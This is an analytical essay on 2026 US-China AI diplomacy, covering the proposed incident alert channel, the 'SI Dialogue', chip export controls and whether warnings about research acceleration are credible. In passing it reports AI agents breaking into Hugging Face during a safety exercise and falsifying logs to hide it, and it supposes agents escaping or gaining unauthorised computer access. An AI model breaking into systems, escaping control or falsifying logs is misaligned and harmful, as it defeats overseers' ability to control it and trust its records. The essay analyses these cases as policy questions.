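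Six weeks after Hagel's speech, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for cyber theft. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), called the facts "deliberately fabricated". Xinhua's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014) reported that China also suspended the joint working group where the two governments had been discussing cyber security.

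Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Pentagon, saw some value in the briefing. In Lawfare's *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber*, he argued that a rival that can't tell what the United States would do will assume the worst. It may then build more cyber weapons or mistake spying for an attack. He thought the briefing could help China read American actions correctly even if China disclosed nothing in return, and that the United States revealed little that was new because much of the doctrine was already public.

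But Goldsmith could not see why Chinese officials would believe any of it. Limits on cyber weapons are even harder to prove than limits on ordinary weapons, and the only proof he could think of was letting the adversary "live in one's networks". For AI acceleration, the equivalent would be letting Chinese engineers work inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

A few months after the briefing, Chinese officials had a specific reason for doubt when newspapers revealed that the United States had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Xi raised the matter with Obama. A state will probably discount a rival's claims of restraint if it learns that the rival was spying on its networks while making them.

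Segal's *What Briefing Chinese Officials on Cyber Really Accomplishes* argues that the US cyber briefings had more to do with deterring China than reassuring it. Chinese officials believe that a stronger country often uses openness to show off its power, while a weaker one needs secrecy to keep its rival uncertain. Segal expected the briefings to make a crisis somewhat safer but to do little to prevent a cyber arms race. China could also see a US warning about AI acceleration as a show of power, since it too would come from the stronger side.

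In the same speech, Hagel gave an example of contact that had worked better. In December 2013 American and Chinese ships came within 46 yards of each other, and he credited a Chinese captain with helping to prevent a collision. The captain had visited the United States three months earlier and learned how its navy operates. Hagel was flattering his hosts, so the story is weak evidence by itself. But it is plausible that officers who know each other's procedures handle accidents better, and neither navy had to reveal a secret advantage for them to learn those procedures.

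### An alert system and a dialogue

The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, since the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In early September 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead them.

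On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan, where trade was also on the agenda. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to be a national security event. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The US refused to discuss chip export controls, the issue China had most consistently wanted to reopen. China's official account of the meeting did not mention the proposal.

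Five days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House said it had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council said the next day that it had agreed to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both described its purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange by November, and the Chinese in November.

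The Trump administration calls AI of any kind "super intelligence", or "SI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". If Washington ever warned China that "SI" was speeding up American research, a Chinese official could not tell whether the term meant superintelligence in the researchers' sense or an ordinary coding assistant.

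Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several incidents, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

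CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the two countries might not be able to cooperate much further. He said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

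### From the November speech to Shenzhen

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing practices would go somewhat further than the September agreement, because specialists who compare tests have to discuss what their models can do.

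Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). According to China's official account, Trump also favoured cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in that account.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this pledge. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

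By late November neither government appeared to have published a launch date for the incident channel or a list of events that would trigger it. The presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit near Miami, whose dates TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) gives as 14 and 15 December. Tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting.

### Why an incident is easier to report than acceleration

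If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and shut them down, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and help Chinese engineers stop the agent. Washington would be admitting a failure, but China would probably discover the damage anyway, and the message might prevent retaliation. China could check the American account against the hospital's records. It would also want the United States to accept a similar message when a Chinese system went wrong.

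A warning about AI acceleration has few of these advantages. Nothing in China has broken, so Chinese officials have no records of their own to check the warning against. The warning may also reveal an American advantage rather than a failure. The leading country has more to report, so neither country can expect an even exchange. Unlike a breach, which happens at a particular time, a gradual speed-up gives officials no obvious moment to call.

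The United States and China could agree to notify each other once AI research was going twice as fast, but that threshold would be meaningless unless they also agreed on the baseline, the tasks and who does the measuring. METR's November estimate for Anthropic might meet the threshold, but the company's own August estimate would not, because the two used different baselines.

Reporting some incidents would also reveal acceleration. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that one category of incident is an accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research. If agents escaped while helping to build a new model, an honest report would have to describe what they had been doing, and perhaps how well they did it. A government that wanted to protect its lead might delay the report or remove those details. In that case, an incident channel would work worst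 for the systems that most worry people who fear losing control of AI.

The United States and China have agreed on little that would cover a warning about acceleration itself. The last column of this table is an inference from what the two governments have published and what Bessent has described.

| Arrangement | Where it appears | Whether it covers acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written statements | It leaves room for the subject but requires neither side to raise it |
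| Incident channel | Both governments' written statements | Only if acceleration comes with an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Perhaps, if the tests measure how well AI does AI research |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | No |

The dialogue is the natural place for a warning, because a participant could raise acceleration as a risk there without setting up a new forum. Sam Bresnick, of the Georgetown centre that published *When AI Builds AI*, told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. American officials could start with the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have already published. This would reveal nothing new about the companies' methods, but China would learn whether the American government believed the figures.

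Nothing obliges them to do this, and Bessent's remarks suggest that they won't. Asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win, he separated human control of weapons from what he called "the SI race", in which "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). Research speed is part of that race, so an administration that thinks this way has a reason to report accidents but little reason to discuss how quickly its companies are improving.

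### Cooperation and chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, six days after Bessent's speech and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could sometimes use one in another country.

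China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the dispute. An obvious way for China to retaliate was to let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month.

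In 2014 an American indictment was enough to stop the cyber talks. This time China complained about the chip rule but went ahead with the summit, and its official account promised more cooperation on AI. The difference is mildly encouraging, but China had other reasons to keep talking. One economist said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" as China tried to stop further export controls. A trade truce was also due to end on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). And neither government had yet used the incident channel to send a message it might regret.

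The chip rule would make an American warning harder to believe. Washington would be telling China that rapid AI progress endangers everyone, days after acting to slow only China's progress. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the danger was an excuse. Amodei's plan to restrict chips first and negotiate later has the same problem.

Trump's public remarks have been inconsistent. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi repeated his call for coordination. Trump then told an American television reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. He also claimed that the United States was leading "by a lot" and said, "I spoke to President Xi about it." He may have meant AI in general. If he meant the lead, he told Xi about it without giving evidence or explaining the danger, and his remark would have been about as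 informative as Truman's to Stalin.

### Whether American statements changed what China did

No evidence shows whether public American statements about AI acceleration have changed China's spending or policy, or led it to show restraint. China took a few actions after those statements, but each has another likely explanation.

Chinese companies have been trying to develop their own chips. Bessent mentioned in November that they were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence. This may be a response to American export controls rather than an attempt to catch up in a race. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expected the controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and the controls began well before the companies published their figures on automated research.

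EconoTimes reports that Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai on 17 July, two months before OpenAI and Anthropic released those figures. He made much the same argument in November, so the figures did not obviously change his position. His appeals for coordination could be a sign of restraint, but he did not offer to slow Chinese research.

China's acceptance of the incident channel may have had more to do with accidents. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, argues that this incident made sustained communication more vital. That fits the idea that a visible failure is more likely than a claim about research speed to persuade a rival to talk. But a single article is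 thin evidence of official thinking, and Beijing may also have accepted the channel because it wanted a successful summit.

According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. This was the opposite of what Washington intended to convey. If Chinese leaders share the commentators' view, an American warning might neither frighten nor reassure them, because they could take it as a plea for time from a country losing its lead, and press on.

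To show that the American statements affected China's behavior, researchers would need evidence such as a Chinese budget increase or internal order that cited American research speed and that chip controls could not explain. The order of events alone won't be enough, as the dispute over AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan shows, because the statements, new chip controls, security incidents and trade talks all came within a few months of one another.

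China could also have responded in secret, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.
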